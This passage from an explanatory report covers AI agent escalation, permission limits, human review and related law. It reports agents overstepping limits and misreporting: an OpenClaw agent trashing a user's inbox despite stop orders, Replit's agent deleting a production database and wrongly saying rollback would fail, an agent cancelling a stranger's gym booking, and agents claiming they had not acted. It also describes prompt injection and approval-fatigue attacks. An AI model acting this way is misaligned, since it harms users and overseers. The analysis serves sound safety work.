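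The threshold is hidden, which is a danger for firms. If a firm replaced one of these models with another and kept the same instructions, the share of cases handled without a person could change drastically.

Telling a model how bad an error is compared with escalating helps in some cases. The researchers told models that an error was four times as bad, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 64.7 to 75.8 percent, and to 87.1 percent when it also reasoned more first. A small Qwen model barely improved until it both had this information and could reason at length, which raised its share from 62.0 to 78.8 percent.

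The researchers then trained the Qwen model to write out the calculation before deciding. It made almost no mistakes, including on a kind of decision they had left out of the training. But they were still giving it the accuracy figure, and when they stopped, it made one up, usually between 75 and 85 percent. Its arithmetic was still correct, but at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time. A model can learn the escalation rule quite easily, but the rule is of little use without a good estimate of p.

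These were all single yes-or-no predictions with known costs, and the researchers supplied information that an agent normally lacks. An agent answering suppliers would have to estimate its chance of success on a job with many possible mistakes.

### Agents that act before they check

In a longer job, the reason to ask may appear only after the agent has started. Anthropic's records show that Claude Code stops to ask more often on complex tasks, but they can't show whether it stops at the right moments. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can test whether an agent does.

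One benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should do the job. The other version contains a single change that makes it wrong to continue, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two records that contradict each other, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that decides at random whether to act can't score above 25 percent on average.

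Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, succeeding on 59.5 percent of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4 percent. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5 percent of the tasks it should have done and stopped correctly in 65.4 percent of the others, compared with 76.5 and 79.0 percent for Opus. Across all the models, the averages were 80.6 percent for acting and 59.1 percent for stopping.

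In one task, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions. A careful travel agent would sort out the new booking before cancelling the old one. Seven models cancelled the flight, leaving the user without a seat, and only then pointed out the contradiction.

Agents often failed despite having the information they needed. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had returned that reason. Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool, and the models handled 67 percent of those pairs correctly on average. When two sources contradicted each other, they handled only 28 percent correctly. Such contradictions are common in offices, for example when an invoice and an order show different amounts.

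Under the cost rule, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. The models didn't do this. On pairs where they had completed the normal version, they stopped correctly in 57.2 percent of the tasks that would have changed something and 58.6 percent of those that only asked for information. In one case, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

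Agents also failed in different ways. In 17.8 percent of runs, the agent took no harmful action but didn't explain that it had stopped or why. In 19.7 percent, it went ahead. In another 2.6 percent, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. These cases are rare but particularly bad for the office manager, because she would have no reason to look for damage.

The experiment has some of the weaknesses described at the start of this section. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, so small differences between models may be due to chance. AI systems generated the tasks, and an AI judge scored part of the results. But three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94 percent of them as well designed. Half the tasks contain a reason to stop, a far larger share than in ordinary office work, so the failure rate on those tasks doesn't predict how often an agent would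 go wrong in a normal week.

The comparison between the two versions is more convincing because they differ in only one respect. It also counts against the idea that capability will be enough. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping, by 13 and 22 percentage points, but later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting and worse at stopping.

A possible remedy is to give the decision to a separate model. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained one to choose whether an agent should ask the user, look something up, take a step it can undo or take one it can't. To get training data, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted option at each and recorded how the job turned out. The best reported gain was a modest 0.0575 on the test's overall score, with a small agent model. The method also needs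 an environment that researchers can copy and replay. A firm could do this with a test database, but it can't send a real supplier four different replies to find out which works best.

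## What an agent is allowed to do, and what can be undone

Suppose three systems each handle 10,000 of the office manager's messages and make ten errors. A spam filter puts ten wanted messages in the spam folder, where she can still find them. An agent with permission to permanently delete mail may destroy ten messages she needed. An agent with permission to send mail sends ten wrong replies, and she can't take them back.

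An agent can decide whether to ask a person by comparing the expected loss from a mistake with the value of the time a question takes. By this rule, an agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time should act alone unless a mistake would lose more than 1,000 times that value. If a question takes 2 minutes, the threshold is the value of about 33 hours of work. A message wrongly sent to the spam folder can be moved back in seconds, but a reply that accepts the wrong price for a year's supplies could easily cost more than 33 hours of work is worth.

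Counting ten errors also assumes that each one affects a single message, which is true of a filter because it decides about messages one at a time. But an agent can often delete everything that matches a search, so one bad command could remove all 10,000 messages.

Only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible, so strict limits on irreversible actions would leave most of an agent's work unaffected.

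### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The agent ran on her own computer using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a user's accounts. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she said she had told it "don't action until I tell you to".

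The agent started moving Yue's mail to the trash in bulk. One command covered everything older than February 15 that wasn't on the agent's list of messages to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" from her phone, then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued until she ran to the computer and shut the software down.

The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the conversation exceeded the amount of text the model could take in at once. The software then compacted the conversation, replacing the earlier part with a shorter version, and Yue concluded that this had removed her instruction to wait. She wasn't certain this was the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought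 she might have missed one.

The agent needed only to read Yue's mail, but it also had permission to trash it, and the only safeguard against that was a sentence in the conversation. Windows Central put the loss at hundreds of emails, while *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that she lost her entire inbox. Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered it, but she didn't say in her posts about the incident whether she did.

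Afterwards the agent wrote a "hard rule" to show its plan and get approval before acting. This rule is also just text for the model to read, so it could fail as the original instruction did.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the programming company Replit. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* explains that he had spent nine days using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them.

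The agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. It contained records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

No barrier separated the agent's workspace from the live data. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that in Replit's older setup, an app under development and its published version shared one database, so a mistake made while building could destroy real records.

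Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. He nearly didn't try, because the agent had told him a rollback would not work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and spent weeks collecting the contacts again, so it helps to know how to restore data before giving an agent access to it.

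### The gym waitlist

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes for him. The agent found that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the first person's place as a test, which moved Andrew up to third.

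The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* says that this cancellation came before Andrew's question, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes it as the agent's response to the question. The order affects how much Andrew is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had invited the result by asking for something that no legitimate feature offered. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, considered that he had not explicitly approved the removal.

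This time the missing limit was in the gym's booking software, which checked who was making a reservation or joining a waitlist, but not whether a cancellation came from the person who held the place. When Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, the agent couldn't, because the software correctly blocked it from adding another customer. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the list, and apparently nobody told them. Most of these details come from the agent's messages to Andrew, and the software company declined to discuss them.

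The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) that he had long used this sort of case as a hypothetical in his talks. He compares such agents to the genie of folklore, which grants a wish in a way the person never wanted.

Yue and Lemkin had chosen to use an agent, and their mail and data were in accounts they controlled. The person on the waitlist hadn't made that choice and had no backup. The office manager can restore her own files, but she too has no backup for an order that a supplier cancelled because of a mistaken email.

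### Text from strangers

All three agents went wrong without anyone trying to mislead them. An agent that reads email or web pages may also read text from people who are trying to mislead it.

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same conversation. It has no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so it may treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction from its user. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A spam filter fooled by a deceptive message can only put it in the wrong folder, but a fooled agent can do anything its permissions allow.

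An error rate measured on ordinary mail is a poor guide to this danger, because ordinary senders aren't trying to cause errors. A dishonest sender can keep trying, and a message that misleads one agent may well mislead others that use the same model.

In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), an expert named Schulz lists three permissions that are particularly risky in combination: access to private data, the ability to communicate with outsiders and exposure to untrusted content. An agent with all three could be tricked into sending private data to a stranger. If an agent can read and summarise mail but can't send anything, a hostile message may spoil the summary but can't make the agent pass the mail on.

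Answering suppliers requires all three, so the office manager can't remove one. She could have the software restrict replies to addresses already in the firm's records. She could also divide the work between two agents. One would read incoming mail and extract only an invoice number and the type of question, and the other would look up the answer without seeing the message. This division would work for questions about payment dates but not for a complaint that needs a careful reading.

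The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends filtering what agents read, but only as a partial solution. It also recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. In one example, a purchasing agent has broad access to a firm's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool that the agent uses can alter contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

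### Why a limit in software is stronger than an instruction

When a model generates a request to delete a message, the harness passes the request to the mail service, which deletes the message if the agent's account has permission and rejects the request otherwise.

An instruction such as "never delete anything" only makes the model less likely to try to delete something. If the model follows it on 99.9 percent of 10,000 occasions, it still makes ten attempts. If the agent's account doesn't have permission to delete, the mail service blocks all ten. It would also block them if the model had lost the instruction, as Yue's apparently did, or if a stranger's email had led the model to disregard it.

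The gym's software shows the difference within a single system. It blocked the agent from adding another customer to the waitlist, even when Andrew told the agent to, but had no check to stop the agent from removing one.

A limit in software covers only the actions its designers thought of. An agent that can't delete a document but can edit it could still erase all its text. One that can run any command on a computer has so many ways to remove a file that blocking the obvious one achieves little. The agencies therefore recommend checking permissions at every request, not just when the agent starts, and making sure it can't change its own permissions or the logs of what it has done.

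Software limits can also have flaws, and agents are getting better at finding them. Anadolu reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a security vulnerability to break out of a sealed test environment. Those agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so they were supposed to look for vulnerabilities, but Andrew's agent found one while booking a gym class.

Instructions are still useful where the user has no control over the software. After the gym incident, TechRadar's Graham Barlow began ending every prompt by telling the agent to use only the options available to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. He can't repair every website his agent visits, so this is a sensible precaution, although the agent may not always follow it.

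### Ordinary safeguards and their gaps

**Read-only access** would have been enough for Yue's request and would have prevented the deletions in her inbox. Replit now gives its agent a read-only copy of live data. However, read-only access doesn't protect private information if the agent has a way to send it out. It also doesn't prevent wrong answers. If the agent reads the wrong delivery date and the office manager relies on it, she will act on the wrong date.

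If an agent can only write **drafts**, a person decides whether to send them. Goldman describes a consultant whose client wanted to automate its messages to investors completely. The AI system wrote good emails but couldn't tell when an investor was losing interest, so a person decided whether to send each one. This protects against mistakes only if the person reads the drafts properly. The software also has to block the agent from sending without approval, because an agent that waits for approval once may not do so the next time. Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's place without permission, but then drafted an email reporting the flaw to the software provider and waited for him to approve it.

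A trash folder lets a user reverse a deletion if she notices it in time. *Tech is overwhelming. Are AI agents the answer?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a columnist who repeatedly deleted reminders to register for an event, without using AI. She found out only when somebody messaged her on WhatsApp, and then easily fixed the problem. If the sender hadn't followed up, the reminders could have stayed in the trash until it emptied. Giving an agent permission to empty the trash removes this protection.

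Spending limits cap the loss from an agent's errors but don't make the errors less frequent. An office manager who limits her agent to $50 per purchase and $200 per week can lose at most $200 a week on its purchases, however badly it chooses. But the limits apply only to payments made through the account that enforces them. They wouldn't stop the agent from sending an email agreeing to buy $5,000 worth of paper, because the email involves no payment at the time.

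The same idea works for other actions. If Yue's mail service had let the agent trash no more than 20 messages an hour, she would have had more time to get to her computer and stop it. The joint guidance recommends limits on agents' use of resources partly because such limits interrupt long-running tasks. But they also slow down legitimate tasks, such as moving 5,000 newsletters.

**Test copies** let an agent make mistakes on data that nobody needs. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which he said would ["prevent this categorically"](LatestLY).

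Replit's agent can now directly change only the development copy of the database. When the user publishes the app, though, changes to that copy's structure carry over to the live database, so removing a column from the copy also deletes that column's live data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval.

Users can also undo the separation between development and production databases. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one builder understood the reasons for having two databases but found the setup "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would bring back the old danger.

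Good results on a test copy can also be misleading. Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a test inbox that was too small to trigger the compaction. A useful copy has to be about as large and untidy as the original.

Version history and backups saved Lemkin's data, but restoring an old version also discards the good work done since. If a backup runs at midnight, the agent damages the database at noon and somebody notices at 5 p.m., restoring the backup loses 17 hours of orders. Staff then have to re-enter them or pick out the damaged records by hand. Restoring the wrong backup on Replit doesn't erase the current data, but Replit warns that getting it back requires help from its support staff. A production database that a user removes completely can be recovered for only seven days.

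A backup restores only what is in the firm's own systems. If the agent has emailed 300 customers the wrong price, the office manager can restore the correct price list in a minute, but she still has to write to all 300 and perhaps honour some orders at the wrong price.

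## What human review catches, what it costs and where the law requires it

Restoring the price list doesn't recall the 300 emails already sent with the wrong price, so the office manager may decide to read each email before the agent sends it. This protects the firm only if she notices a wrong price. People are bad at noticing rare mistakes, and the agent's mistakes become rarer as it improves.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

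Engineers met this problem in control rooms long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which often means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. She cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can alert people to a fault instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

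Plant managers sometimes tried to keep operators alert by making them log readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The office manager can likewise press an "approve" button without taking in what she is approving.

A firm usually automates a job because the machine does it faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to check that the machine did it correctly, a task Bainbridge called impossible. If an agent compares 400 invoices in a minute, for example, the office manager can't repeat the comparison at that speed and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

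People also lose skills they don't use. An office manager who hasn't negotiated with a supplier for a year may forget which discounts are normal and be less able to spot a bad one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice.

Approving an agent's actions differs from watching a dial because each request at least interrupts the person and requires a decision. It can also be harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what a careful approver has to do, including follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what each step might lead to. A request to run one command gives the approver very little of the information needed to do this.

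### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't warn them.

A trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan tested the first kind of error. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references.

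The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups of 22. One group saw the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant belonged to then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

The doctors with unchanged advice scored 84.9 percent on average, compared with 73.3 percent for the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

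These averages include the three cases in which the second group also got unchanged advice. If that group did as well on those cases as the first group, its first choice was right in about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). The second group therefore rejected a lot of bad advice but still did much worse than doctors who hadn't seen it.

The trial was small, and errors in half the cases are far more than a doctor would normally see. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with the faulty advice than they would have with none. But the doctors had been trained to question the model and were free to ignore it, which makes the drop harder to dismiss.

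Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, supposedly with the help of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

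People are also less likely to correct a machine when the correction takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An office manager who can approve a reply with one click but must rewrite it to reject it is similarly tempted to let mistakes through.

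### When people do catch mistakes

People sometimes trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. In both groups, people rejected correct AI advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. A reviewer who rejects correct advice can make a good system's results worse.

Cardiologists have also done well as reviewers. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. When a cardiologist oversaw AMIE, the cardiologist usually identified the fabrications, and the two together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists were working in their own field and often described the fabrications as mild. One example was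 a heart abnormality that the scan report didn't explicitly mention, which a reader could check against the report.

Whether reviewers catch an error also depends heavily on how visible it is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible test, and sometimes had a defect that the available tests didn't detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and remained confident in the code. Some made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

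The researchers also recorded participants' gaze, heart signals and clicks, because someone can look busy without examining anything important. In earlier interviews for the same project, one person recalled checking more carefully after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. A firm can't count on such obvious errors to alert reviewers, since the errors it most needs them to find often look normal.

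### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how often people would stop an agent from doing something dangerous. In the test, 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor, worked on programming tasks with Claude Code and approved or rejected its actions. Once in each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

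Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. About 17 percent blocked it early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check given the same commands blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

At least in this test, a person clicking through every request added almost nothing to the automated check. The testers blocked only six commands that the check let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

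Anthropic also reported that users approve 97 percent of individual permission requests in ordinary use but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them. The company believes that many people approve requests by reflex. This is plausible, but the 97 percent doesn't prove it, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, that reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. The 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because users can also reject a plan for other reasons, such as preferring another design.

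The test has other limits. Anthropic gains if people accept the automated check, because it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who adopted the check completed about 25 percent more code changes. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the files. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Those who had already approved 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, perhaps by working faster and reading less.

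The difference was smaller in real use but in the same direction. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those using the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and users had chosen which method to use, so the two groups may have had different tasks. Because all the sessions had been flagged, neither figure is the rate for ordinary sessions.

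A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests, so they had no human approvals for the automated check to replace. Users could still watch the agent and interrupt it, which experienced users do more often than beginners.

On August 14, 2026, the automated check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless users had chosen a different setting. On October 22, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business and its customers depend on.

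### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost if

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of a review.

Suppose the office manager's agent gets 1 percent of its replies wrong, and each wrong reply costs 500 euros. Reviewing a reply takes two minutes of her time, which costs 1 euro at 30 euros an hour. Without review, mistakes cost an average of 5 euros per reply. The next table shows how much of that she saves at different catch rates.

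| Share of errors caught | Saved per reply | Saved after paying for the review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.25 | −€0.75 |
| 13.6% | €0.68 | −€0.32 |
| 20% | €1.00 | €0.00 |
| 90% | €4.50 | €3.50 |

The review costs more than it saves if the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's average tester, but it is well worth the cost if she catches 90 percent of errors. The earlier rule for when an agent should ask a person assumed that the person always answers correctly. This rule drops that assumption, which can completely change the result.

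If the agent improves until only one reply in 1,000 is wrong, even a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors saves 45 cents per reply, which is less than the review costs. She would probably also catch a smaller share of them, because she would see them so rarely. Firms therefore have a good financial reason to stop reviewing cheap, reliable work.

The result is different when errors are expensive. If an error costs 50,000 euros and happens once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches only 13.6 percent of these errors still saves 6.80 euros for each euro spent. But more than 86 percent of them get through, so the review isn't a reliable safeguard.

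The rule also leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting correct replies. If the reviewer rejects 2 percent of correct replies and each rejection wastes 20 euros, this costs about 40 cents per reply and lowers the best result in the table from 3.50 to 3.10 euros. Reviewing a reply after it has gone out also saves less, because part of the loss can no longer be avoided.

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the hardest number to find. A firm can count its reviews and estimate what a wrong price costs, but it doesn't see the errors its reviewers miss. Anthropic's vendor dealt with this by planting an error. The office manager could ask a colleague to mix 20 old replies known to be wrong into the ones she reviews. If she stops only three of them, her review catches roughly 15 percent. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often just to keep its operator alert, because the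 operator would stop trusting it. An occasional test that people know about in advance should do less damage.

### Every case, a sample, the plan or only the risky actions

Reviewing everything is expensive, and the long run of harmless cases wears down reviewers' attention. If 100 of 10,000 replies are wrong, as in the earlier example, a careful reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors would find 90, while a tired one who catches 13.6 percent would find about 14.

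| What a person reviews | Cost of reviews | Errors that get through | Cost of those errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | 100 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Every reply, tired reviewer | €10,000 | 86.4 | €43,200 | €53,200 |
| Every reply, careful reviewer | €10,000 | 10 | €5,000 | €15,000 |
| Random 5%, careful reviewer | €500 | 95.5 | €47,750 | €48,250 |
| Riskiest 10%, holding 80 of the errors, careful reviewer | €1,000 | 28 | €14,000 | €15,000 |

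Carefully reviewing every reply costs as much in total as carefully reviewing only the riskiest tenth. But it takes about 333 hours of close attention instead of about 33, so a reviewer is far more likely to stay careful when reading only the tenth. Reviewing only a tenth depends on knowing which replies are risky. If that tenth contains only ten of the errors, the total cost rises to 46,500 euros.

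Risky actions are often easier to recognise than doubtful answers. Software can detect that an email accepts a price or that a command deletes a table, even if nothing suggests that the agent is wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions as one form of oversight that goes beyond simply approving or rejecting. It also reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately. An attacker could, for example, hide one harmful request among dozens of routine ones.

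A random sample is useful mainly for estimating how often the agent fails, and the estimate is accurate only if the reviewers are careful. If a sample of 500 replies contained five errors, a tired reviewer would find fewer than one on average, and the firm would underestimate the agent's error rate by a factor of about seven.

Reviewing a plan instead of each action is another way to require less of the reviewer's attention. Approving 50 actions at ten seconds each takes more than eight minutes, while reading a short plan might take two. A plan also shows the purpose of the work, so the office manager can see that the agent intends to cancel an order she wanted to change. A single request to open the order wouldn't reveal that. But a sound plan can still produce a wrong number, and the agent may depart from the plan unless software limits it to what she approved. Plan review therefore works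 best with a separate approval for the few actions that nobody can undo.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three arrangements. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

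One group approved or rejected every action and blocked 59.6 percent of the seven unnecessary ones. A second group approved or rejected only the ten actions that a model had flagged in advance, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9 percent. The second group spent an average of 120 seconds on its decisions, compared with 142 for the first. Cutting the number of requests nearly in half reduced protection only slightly here, partly because the model had flagged all seven unnecessary actions. However, the study wasn't designed to test the difference between these two groups.

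Participants in the third group set their own rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only 97 of 245 unnecessary actions, or about 40 percent. The rules did little harm, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They later approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about.

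After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the third group did reliably worse than the first but not the second. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, and some of the approvals may have been sensible. For example, almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the study counted as going too far.

Participants in all three groups blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The actions were described in plain language, the session was short and more than a third of the requests were unnecessary, so people had reason to keep checking. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors mattered most, but the contrast fits Bainbridge's point about rare events.

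*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they already mix setting limits beforehand, following the work as it happens and reviewing it afterwards, depending on the risk, how much they trust the agent and how much time they have. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A product that stops asking after 50 quick approvals could therefore remove a check that the user still wants.

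### European law on automated decisions

The law sometimes requires human review even when a firm finds it too expensive. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions typically include refusing someone a loan, but not moving an advertisement to a spam folder.

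Under the article's exceptions, an organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make the contract exception easier to use.

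A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a person approves whatever the software recommends. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be meaningful and more than a "token gesture". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so having a bank employee sign the refusal makes little difference.

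Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or assess whether someone can get credit. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

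These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that took effect that July delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. An agent that answers ordinary questions about invoices isn't in the high-risk category in any case.

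### California's rule on firing

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers a narrower subject. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text, which excludes a "spam email filter" from the systems it covers.

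An employer that relies mainly on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. The employer must also notify the employee in writing that it relied mainly on the system and that a human reviewed the result. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of $500, and courts can order further remedies.

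This is more demanding than asking a manager to click "approve", because she has to find support for the decision. But an employer can satisfy the text using the same data the system used. If a warehouse scanner wrongly recorded that a worker was idle, a manager who checks the recommendation only against the scanner's records will confirm the mistake. Talking to the worker's supervisor would be a much better check.

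It's also unclear when the duty begins. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* says the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and the courts will probably settle its meaning. An employer might claim that a score was only one factor among many. But once a worker shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

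Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes Newsom's objection that the bill burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The final law requires review only for decisions that can lead to people losing their jobs, where an error does serious harm and the person affected can usually supply evidence.

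### Who answers for a chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case described earlier, concerned who was responsible for a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody had reviewed. Jake Moffatt, the customer who received the answer, took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

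The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

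A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and a firm that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defense. Still, the result is consistent with how the law usually treats what a business tells its customers. If the office manager's agent promises a supplier the wrong price, the firm will probably have trouble blaming the software.

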